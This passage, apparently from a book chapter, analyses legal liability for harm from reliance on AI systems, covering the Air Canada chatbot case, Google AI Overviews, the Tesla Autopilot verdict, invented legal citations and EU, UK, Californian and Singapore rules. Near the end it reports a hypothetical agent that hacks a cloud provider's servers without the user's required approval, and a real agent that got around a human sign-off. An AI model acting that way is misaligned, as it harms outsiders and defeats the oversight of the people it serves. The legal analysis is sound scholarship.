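Sixty years later, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, applied the same type of claim, negligent misrepresentation, to a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights for the funeral. According to the airline's chatbot, customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Moffatt did so, but the airline refused because its policy did not cover completed trips.

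To succeed, Moffatt had to prove five things.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| A duty of care | Air Canada owed one because it was selling a service to a consumer |
| An untrue or misleading statement | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy |
| Negligence | The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Reasonable reliance | Moffatt believed the chatbot, and had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong |
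| A resulting loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare |

Air Canada denied that it was liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

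The damages were C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fare would have cost. (They should have been C$670.88. The tribunal made two slips of C$10 when it added up the fares, both in the airline's favour.)

The finding on reliance is less obvious than it may look, because the chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct rule, and the customer could have found the contradiction by following the link. The tribunal replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to compare two parts of its website.

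Against the first of those points, a page about bereavement travel is arguably a better guide to the policy than a chatbot that answers questions about everything. But Moffatt asked the question on 11 November 2022, before ChatGPT's release made it widely known that chatbots can invent answers. A court might expect someone asking today to be a little more suspicious.

A better argument for the tribunal's conclusion is that the airline could check the chatbot's answers with less total effort than its customers could. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the chatbot is wrong about a refund worth C$650. Reading the policy would save her C$6.50 on average, so it is only just worth a few minutes of her time. The airline could compare the chatbot's answer with the policy once and protect every customer who asks. It also already knew the policy, which the customer was trying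 to find out.

The decision has drawn attention, but it doesn't bind other courts, and neither side had an outside lawyer. In an email discussion among scholars of private law, Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. It is still a useful example because it goes through each element of the claim and shows where a customer could have lost.

### People harmed because others believed an AI summary

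In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a German publisher together with a German word for a scam. Google's AI Overview, the summary shown with search results, stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices and connected two related publishing companies with firms that had nothing to do with them. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing-news site, the first source the overview cited did not mention the publishers.

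On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction (case 26 O 869/26) that forbids Google from repeating most of these claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts had previously held search engines liable only after someone notified them of an obvious infringement, but the Munich judges gave three reasons for treating an overview differently.

First, the overview summarised other people's pages in its own words, under its own headings, and gave users advice on what to do, rather than just listing the pages. Second, it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. Third, victims would otherwise have had little protection, because they couldn't sue the linked websites for claims those websites had never published.

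Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the judges replied that being able to disprove a statement through further research doesn't normally free the speaker from liability. They compared the overview to a newspaper teaser that makes sense by itself, for which a publisher is responsible even if many readers never open the article. This overview gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every overview.

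Even a user who checked the links might often have been unable to tell a true answer from an invented one. In an analysis cited by The Decoder, the AI start-up Oumi found that 91 per cent of answers in Google's overviews were correct, but that the linked sources did not support 56 per cent of those correct answers.

The publishers had not relied on the overview. They were harmed because other people might believe it, so the court had no need to ask whether the publishers had been careless. Google's argument about checking is weaker than Air Canada's because Moffatt could have clicked on a link, but the publishers could not make thousands of strangers do so. A user who lost money by believing a false overview would have to bring a different claim and show that her reliance was reasonable. The Munich ruling might help her, but it doesn't decide that question.

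The publishers lost on two smaller requests and had to pay a fifth of the costs between them. Google said in June 2026 that it was reviewing the judgment, which was not yet final, and PPC Land later reported in its account of the written reasons that Google can still appeal.

### The Tesla driver who dropped his phone

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S using Autopilot. Autopilot could steer the car within its lane and control its speed, but the driver had to keep watching the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on roads like this one, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He then dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo,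 suffered severe injuries.

Much of the evidence appears in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims could go to trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alert and did not brake. Autopilot switched off with a visual warning about 1.65 seconds before the crash, while McGee was looking at the floor.

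McGee's testimony about what he expected from the car helped both sides. He said he knew that the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop for signs or traffic lights, and that he was responsible for watching the road. He also said he thought Autopilot would help him avoid collisions and would stop for a parked car. He could accept that watching the road was his job and still believe the car would save him if he looked away for a moment.

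The car had recorded many signs that McGee was relying on Autopilot too much. When a driver repeatedly ignored warnings to pay attention, the car disabled Autopilot, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He often pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On the fatal journey, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

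The judge dismissed the claim of negligent misrepresentation before trial, according to Fortune (2025). The families had cited a Tesla commercial in which the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", but there was no evidence that McGee had seen it. The case therefore went to trial on whether the car's design and warnings were defective.

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains the two main criticisms of the design, which are that drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not built for and that the car did too little to make sure they were paying attention. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane county road. The manual was evidence both that McGee should have known better and that Tesla knew where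 its system should not be used.

### How the jury reached $243 million

Under comparative fault, the jury divides the blame between the parties, and the compensation each owes follows from its share, so one party's carelessness does not decide the whole case. In the Tesla case, the jury found McGee 67 per cent at fault and Tesla 33 per cent. *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (Hanson Bridgett, 2025) gives the date of this finding as 1 August 2025, and the Expert Institute reports how much the jury awarded.

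| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33 per cent of the compensation | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total that Tesla must pay | $242.57 million |

Tesla doesn't have to pay McGee's share of the compensation, about $86 million. The families had sued him separately and settled for an undisclosed sum. If a driver in his position has little money or insurance, dividing the compensation this way can leave the victims with much less than the jury thought they had lost.

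The split also avoids making the operator a moral crumple zone, since McGee took most of the blame but not all of it. The outcome may have depended partly on who the victims were. Marquette notes that in an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides Leon and Angulo had not chosen to rely on Autopilot, so nobody could say they should have checked it.

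Punitive damages, which punish a defendant's conduct rather than repay a loss, make up more than four-fifths of the award against Tesla. The jury's division of fault did not reduce them. If the jury had found Tesla only 10 per cent at fault and awarded the same punitive damages, Tesla would still have owed about $213 million.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. She said that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

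*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) presents the business case against the verdict. The families' lawyers had argued that the car should also have had a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber replies that such features were not customary in 2019 and that buyers did not expect them. It adds that more automatic braking could cause accidents by making cars stop for hazards that don't exist. It also argues that manufacturers will drop useful safety features if each one exposes them to claims that they should have added more.

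The Chamber's best argument is about what caused the crash. The families' own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and that blocking Autopilot would not have stopped him from accelerating. Drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign. But a civil jury only has to decide what was more likely than not.

The argument about new technology is less convincing, because Tesla could have done more with what the car already had. One of the families' experts said that a longer wait after each strikeout would have prevented the crash, though Tesla called this opinion speculative. A longer wait would have needed no camera or new sensor.

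The punitive damages may be the most vulnerable part of the award. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026) reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the "net" compensation. Three times Tesla's share would be about $128 million, reducing the total to about $170 million. The choice of compensation figure matters because the $200 million punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's share but only about 1.6 times the full compensation.

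In September 2026 the families told the appeals court that the jury had enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still asking the court to set aside the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness for the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

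### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts have been much less forgiving when the person who relied on a system was a professional. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which Roberto Mata sued the airline in New York, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee. His lawyers filed a document citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the airline's lawyers couldn't find them. One of Mata's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes.

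Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but said that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. The fine was partly for standing by court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, even after the airline and the judge had questioned them. Asking ChatGPT to confirm its own answer gave the lawyers no independent evidence that the decisions were real.

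The English High Court heard two similar cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). In one, a barrister representing a homeless man in a claim against a council had cited five decisions that did not exist. She denied using AI to draft the document, and the judges did not accept her explanation. A judge had earlier ordered her and the law centre she was working with to pay the council £2,000 each for wasted costs. In the other, a solicitor's filings contained 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. His client had done the research using AI, and the solicitor had relied on that research without checking it.

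The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's research, so the solicitor could not pass it to his client or to a chatbot. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators. They also told the heads of barristers' chambers and the managers of law firms to take practical steps to prevent such failures, which places some of the responsibility on the deployer.

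Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which courts have dealt with AI-invented material. It had passed 500 cases by the end of 2025 and was still growing. Many involve people without a lawyer. The total doesn't measure how often lawyers rely on invented cases, because the database leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed and the many filings in which AI caused no problem.

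### Why professionals have to check more

Moffatt and Mata's lawyers both believed a confident, false answer from a chatbot. Unlike Moffatt, the lawyers could check theirs easily and almost conclusively by looking up the case in a legal database. At £120 an hour, a five-minute search costs £10. If one in 100 AI-supplied citations is invented, and each invented one costs the people involved £2,000, leaving a citation unchecked costs £20 on average.

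Much of that loss falls on other people. The opposing lawyers spend hours looking for a case that doesn't exist, the judge may rely on it, and the client may lose a claim that deserved to win. A lawyer who considered only her own time might sensibly skip the search, like the operator in the earlier example whose errors harmed a stranger. Her professional duty makes her take other people's losses into account. Clients also pay a lawyer partly so they don't have to check the law themselves.

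It also matters who gave the information. Moffatt asked Air Canada about its own policy, which the airline wrote and could have looked up. ChatGPT's supplier doesn't decide what the law is and had not undertaken to advise Mata's lawyers. A traveller who got the same wrong answer about bereavement fares from ChatGPT would have no claim against Air Canada, because the airline would have told her nothing.

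A court will therefore not always excuse a consumer for failing to check. The jury put two-thirds of the fault on McGee even though he was a consumer. He needed no training to look at the road, the car had warned him repeatedly, and he was putting strangers at risk.

### When disclaimers work

A supplier or deployer can try to avoid a duty by telling people not to rely on its system. In *Hedley Byrne*, a disclaimer protected the bankers because they attached it to the answer itself. They were giving a free opinion to another business, which could have refused to extend credit or asked for security.

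The House of Lords rejected a similar disclaimer in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989). Mrs Smith paid for a valuation of a modest house through her mortgage lender. The surveyor didn't notice that a chimney had lost its support, and the chimney later fell through the roof. Both the application form and the report contained a disclaimer of responsibility. The judges held that the disclaimer was unreasonable under unfair terms legislation, because surveyors knew that most buyers of such houses relied on the lender's valuation and did not pay for another.

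Lord Griffiths suggested considering whether the two sides had equal bargaining power, whether the person could practicably have got advice elsewhere, how difficult the task was, and which side could better bear or insure against the loss. All four factors seem to favour someone like Moffatt over the airline, including difficulty, since stating one's own refund policy correctly isn't hard. A large company that buys an AI system, negotiates the contract and has staff to test the output would find it much harder to escape a disclaimer.

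Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms, but that defence failed because it never put them in evidence before the tribunal. Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, wondered whether the airline was referring to a clause saying that only the written contract counts, and whether such a clause would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada. The tribunal did not have to decide these questions.

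Warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that a Georgia court decided in 2025. When a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, it generated a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and, during the conversation, a warning that it couldn't open the link he had given it. He soon established that the claim was false. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact.

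This looks like the opposite of the Munich ruling, and the two cases differed in both facts and law. Only one person saw the false claim about Walters, and he did not believe it. The overview about the publishers was visible to anyone who made the right search, and it contained no warning. The Georgia judge also found that Walters had not shown negligence or any loss, so OpenAI might have won even without its warnings.

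A disclaimer is also less persuasive when the product allows or encourages the use it warns against. Tesla told drivers in its manual not to use Autosteer on roads like the one where Benavides Leon died, but the car let McGee use it there. Google told the Munich court that users should not blindly trust its overviews, but it offered the overviews as a quicker way to get an answer.

The experiments described earlier found that general warnings do little to stop people from following wrong advice. If a court accepts a standard line saying that AI can make mistakes as a complete defence, the user bears the loss without having had much help in avoiding it. A court has better reason to shift responsibility to the user when a warning was attached to a particular doubtful answer, because that warning told her when checking was worth her time.

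## Laws that fix responsibility in advance

A legislature can decide who will pay for a system's errors before an accident happens, rather than leaving a court to divide the loss afterwards. This gives those who would pay a reason to prevent the errors. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to charge the cost of an accident to whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

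### Who can prevent an error most cheaply

Whether an operator checks a system's output can depend on who pays for its errors. In the earlier examples, the operator's system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, an uncaught error causes a loss of 500, and a check costs 20 and catches 80 per cent of errors. If she bears the whole loss, she checks, because checking cuts her average cost from 50 to 30 per case.

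If she pays only a quarter of the loss and strangers bear the rest, an error costs her 125. Not checking then costs her an average of 12.50 per case, while checking costs 22.50. She doesn't check, and the total cost rises to 50. The same happens if she is liable for the whole loss but can afford to pay only a quarter of it.

The supplier may have a cheaper remedy. Suppose it can cut the error rate to 4 per cent by spending 5 per case. Making it pay for every error then brings the total cost down to 25, of which 20 is the loss from the remaining errors. But if the improvement costs 25 per case, the supplier will still make it, because the resulting total of 45 is less than the 50 it would otherwise pay. That total is higher than if the operator had been liable and had checked.

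| Who pays for errors | What they do | Total cost per case if the improvement costs 5 | Total cost per case if it costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, in full | Checks | 30 | 30 |
| Operator, a quarter | Nothing | 50 | 50 |
| Supplier, in full | Improves the system | 25 | 45 |

The best rule therefore depends on who can prevent the error most cheaply, which differs from one system to another.

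The table assumes that the supplier and the operator don't bargain. If they do, the legal rule matters less, as the economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960. A fully liable operator would pay up to 10 per case for the improvement, so a supplier who could make it for 5 would sell it to her. Strangers can rarely join such a deal, so they depend on the law to make somebody pay for their losses.

The law can also make a person liable for any harm she causes, which is strict liability, or only for harm she causes through carelessness, which is negligence. Steven Shavell compared the two rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). The operator checks under either rule, provided that courts treat a failure to check as negligent. Under negligence, she pays only the 20 for checking, and the strangers bear the remaining average loss of 10. If using the system is worth 25 per case to her, she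 will use it even though the total cost is 30. Under strict liability, she would bear the full 30 and stop using it.

Legislators rarely have figures like these. They also have other aims, such as making sure the affected person can find out what happened and be compensated.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

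The word "solely" leaves room for evasion. A company could have an employee approve whatever the software recommends and then claim that a human decided. Two companies can also split the process, with one producing a score and the other acting on it. This happened in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court (the CJEU) better known by the name of the German credit agency SCHUFA.

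A lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. The agency gave her the score and a rough outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

If the judges had accepted that argument, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain an automated decision, because it had not made one. The lender would have made the decision but generally would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The judges closed this gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies, even if nobody complains.

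The ruling relies on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). This finding shows how much the score influenced banks, but not whether they over-relied on it, since a bank that always follows an accurate score may be lending sensibly. Article 22 applies anyway, because its purpose is to let applicants understand and challenge the result, which they need to be able to do even if most scores are right.

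It is unclear how strongly a lender must draw on a score before the rule applies. A bank that refuses 60 per cent of low scorers, after looking at their other circumstances, is harder to classify than one that refuses nearly all of them. The agency's legal position therefore depends partly on how lenders use its scores. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden so that it could decide whether German law provides an exception. That court had already doubted that it does, because the German statute regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

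A lender can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having its staff genuinely consider each application. It may also try to avoid the article by having staff only appear to do so, so it matters how a law defines human oversight.

### Requiring a person to oversee the system

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many that employers use for hiring and lenders use for credit scoring. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Suppliers must also enable overseers to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output, known in the article as automation bias.

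Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The duties in both articles were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 for AI built into products already subject to EU safety rules. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

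The requirement about automation bias is probably weaker than it looks. Skitka's students all knew their automated aid could be wrong and still followed many of its false recommendations. Authority may matter more, because it addresses a different cause of errors, which is being unable to act on doubts. A Post Office helpline worker who doubted Horizon could have done little without the power to suspend a subpostmaster's debt.

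In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and objects to the whole approach. He argues that people often can't provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring it anyway can make matters worse, because an agency can point to the human overseer to justify a system it should not have adopted, and can blame that person when the system fails. The policies would then create the moral crumple zones that Elish describes.

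The operator's figures show that poor oversight can cost more than none. Her system causes an average loss of 50 per case if nobody checks it. A check costs 20, so a compulsory check pays for itself only if it catches more than 40 per cent of errors. If it catches only 13.6 per cent, the share of Anthropic's testers who refused a planted dangerous command, the total cost rises to about 63 per case. An agency that adopted the system expecting checks to catch 80 per cent of errors would have been badly misled.

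Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it proposes. Under his proposal, the public could then review the plan. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove people from decisions.

The best reply to Green is that oversight sometimes works, and the law can require the conditions that make it work. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, who had other information about each family and could override the risk score, were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The AI Act takes a step toward this by requiring that overseers have competence and authority. An overseer who can change a decision also helps the person affected, who may know that the system is wrong about her. Somebody who received a false Robodebt letter needed an official who could cancel the debt, even if that official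 would never have noticed the error unaided.

This reply supports some kinds of oversight but doesn't address the worry that weak oversight will make bad systems look acceptable. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, but a regulator could measure the share they do catch by planting known errors, as an employer can. A deployer whose staff missed most of them would have difficulty claiming that its oversight was effective.

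### Making the supplier pay for defective software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. It explicitly includes software, and its preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

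A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions and presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Foreseeable use matters for over-reliance because people tend to stop watching systems that rarely fail, so a claimant could argue that a supplier should have designed for an inattentive user. No court has had a chance to rule on that argument under the new rules, which cover only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

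Unlike in the table, the supplier doesn't pay for every error. A cancer detector that misses two tumours in every 100 may still be as safe as patients are entitled to expect. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while the product was under the manufacturer's control.

Several of the rules would have helped people in the position of the subpostmasters, who had to challenge Horizon without its error logs. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove, for instance because the technology is complex. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.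 English criminal courts, by contrast, presumed that a computer had been working properly.

The subpostmasters would have gained little from the directive, because it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property and data that people use for work, and it does not cover purely financial losses, such as a false debt or Moffatt's air fare.

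Where the directive does apply, the victim of an operator's over-reliance is in a stronger position than the families in the Tesla case, who could not collect the driver's two-thirds share from Tesla. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a defective car and a distracted driver together injure a pedestrian, the manufacturer owes her full compensation and may then try to recover some of it from the driver. The court can reduce the award if the pedestrian was also at fault. The manufacturer can't limit by contract what it owes her.

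A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries have been slow to pass them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a client briefing written less than four months before the 9 December 2026 deadline, reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. The national laws will also differ. Finland plans to keep denying manufacturers the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, and the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier for claimants to benefit from a presumption.

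### Immunity for the person in the driving seat

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* reduces what the law expects of the operator of a self-driving car. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who sits where she could control the car while an approved self-driving feature drives it. With some exceptions, she commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light.

In exchange, the government approves only cars that should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a standard quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Each approved car also needs an authorised self-driving entity, which might be its manufacturer. This entity is responsible for how the car drives, as SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains. If the entity gives false safety information that leads to a death or serious injury, it may face criminal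 charges, according to Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation*.

George McGee in Florida and Rafaela Vasquez in Arizona both had to watch a system that was doing most of the driving, the kind of job Bainbridge thought people did badly. The British immunity removes that job while the feature is on, but it doesn't cover driver-assistance systems that still need a person to watch the road.

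The user-in-charge must still take over when the car demands it. She keeps her immunity for a transition period after the demand and then normally loses it, even if she hasn't touched the wheel. If she takes over and drives carelessly, she can be guilty of an offence that results partly from her driving. The crew of Flight 447 showed how hard it can be to understand a situation that a machine has just handed over, so the value of the immunity depends heavily on how clear the demand is and how long the transition period lasts.

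Other exceptions concern things she can easily control. She loses the immunity if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't approved to. She remains responsible for unpaid tolls and for where she leaves the car parked. These exceptions fit Calabresi's principle fairly well, because the supplier can't easily stop her from leaving the car on a double yellow line.

A user who claims the immunity in court must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time, and usually that the transition period had not ended. Her evidence is likely to be in the car's data. If the company that holds the data could face sanctions itself, she may have some of the same difficulty as the subpostmasters.

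The immunity covers only criminal offences. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* describes how injured people get compensation through insurers under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. They can therefore claim without first working out whether the person or the software was driving. In August 2024 ministers had not yet brought the sections on immunity into force.

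### Ruling out the claim that the AI acted alone

California has taken a more modest step by removing a single defence. Under section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Lawmakers passed the rule in 2025 as Assembly Bill 316, and the law firm Baker Botts gives its starting date as 1 January 2026.

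The bill should change few verdicts, although its author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for senators, found no case in which the defence had succeeded. The only attempt it cites is *Moffatt*, which Air Canada lost. The bill may still discourage companies from raising the defence and wasting a claimant's time.

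Technology and business groups feared that the bill would prevent defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Senators amended it to make clear that defendants can still dispute causation, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so it doesn't settle whether the supplier, deployer or operator is responsible.

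The defences the law left in place may matter more than the one it removed. Matthias argued that there is a responsibility gap because nobody could have predicted what a learning machine would do. A Californian defendant can no longer blame the machine, but can still argue that a reasonable company would not have foreseen the harm. If a court agrees, the victim may recover nothing in a negligence claim.

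### Long chains and AI agents

These laws are easiest to apply when it is clear who supplied a system, who used it and what it produced. But AI agents, which carry out tasks over several steps with little supervision, often involve many more companies. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asked a group of lawyers, academics, officials and company staff to consider who should pay when an agent causes harm. The authority's discussion paper *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (May 2026) reports their views without recommending a policy.

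The paper's main example is a personal-assistant agent that can use a web browser. Company Y built it on another developer's model and sold it to a user, Alice. She has told it to ask her before it makes a purchase or opens sensitive data that she hasn't authorised. She then asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight.

Alice's details are in a document on the servers of a cloud company, Z. The servers are down for maintenance, and the agent hacks into them. This disrupts Z's business and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers become victims of identity theft. According to its recorded reasoning, the agent would normally have asked permission for something this serious, but Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

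It is hard to say who decided to attack Z. Alice set the goal, Y designed the agent, and the developer trained the model, but none of them chose the attack. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the judges could treat the number that one company passed to another as the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR wouldn't help Z in any case, since it protects people about whom a system makes decisions, not companies that happen to obstruct its goal.

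In an earlier Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate because of a technical fault. Most of the judges connected the program's actions to a person by looking at what the programmer knew when he wrote it, and they upheld the trades. One dissenting judge preferred to consider whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the price as a mistake. The first approach is hard to apply to an agent that can do things its programmer never considered, while the second makes it less certain which deals a court will uphold.

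Oversight also did little in Alice's case, because the agent acted without the approval her rule required. IMDA gives a real example in which an agent needed a head of engineering to approve a software change. He was off work and in another time zone, and the agent found a way around the requirement. Watching an agent all night would defeat the purpose of having one. The group discussed keeping human approval for the riskiest actions and letting routine ones through, which would reduce how many requests people have to read. But this works only if the agent can't bypass the approval step.

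Strict liability for suppliers would spare victims having to find out which company was at fault, but someone would still have to decide which suppliers should pay. The paper lists seven kinds of party, from the model's developer to outsiders whom the agent harms. The developer has the most control over the model's behavior but knows little about how customers will use it, while the deployer and the user know more about the task but can't change the model. Even the EU's directive would probably not cover most of the losses here, because Z's losses were commercial and the identity-theft victims mainly lost money.

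Sharing the loss can weaken the reason to prevent it. The supplier's improvement in the earlier example cost 5 per case and prevented an average loss of 30. If all seven parties split the loss equally, the supplier would save itself only about 4.30 by making the improvement, so it wouldn't make it. Dividing the loss according to who could have prevented it would avoid this problem, but the group expected disputes over who that was to be slow and technical.

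Some members of the group also feared that strict liability would treat careful companies no differently from careless ones. A technology chief at Singapore's GovTech agency argues in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* that it would even remove the incentive to test properly. That doesn't follow if each company pays for the errors its own product causes. The strictly liable supplier in the table, for example, spends 5 on safety because doing so saves it 30. The objection is much stronger against a scheme that charges every company in the chain regardless of what it did.

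California's rule would stop Y from arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but Y could still argue that nobody would expect a booking assistant to commit a cyberattack. Under the negligence law that the paper describes, only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, not the way it came about. A company that runs a trading agent can foresee financial losses, so it can't escape liability just because the agent caused them by stealing from other users. Data theft is less clearly a foreseeable type of harm from an agent that books classes. Some members replied that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so companies that release them have accepted the risk. If courts took that view, the foreseeability defence would protect hardly anyone.

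Most of the group thought ordinary contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, though claimants would struggle to prove theirs. The group included academics, private lawyers and staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which could have to pay under strict liability. They discussed making a single company compensate the victim first and then recover money from the others. Choosing that company by its wealth or its closeness to the victim would get people paid sooner. But whoever could have prevented the attack would have little reason to prevent the next one unless the later proceedings correctly identified them.
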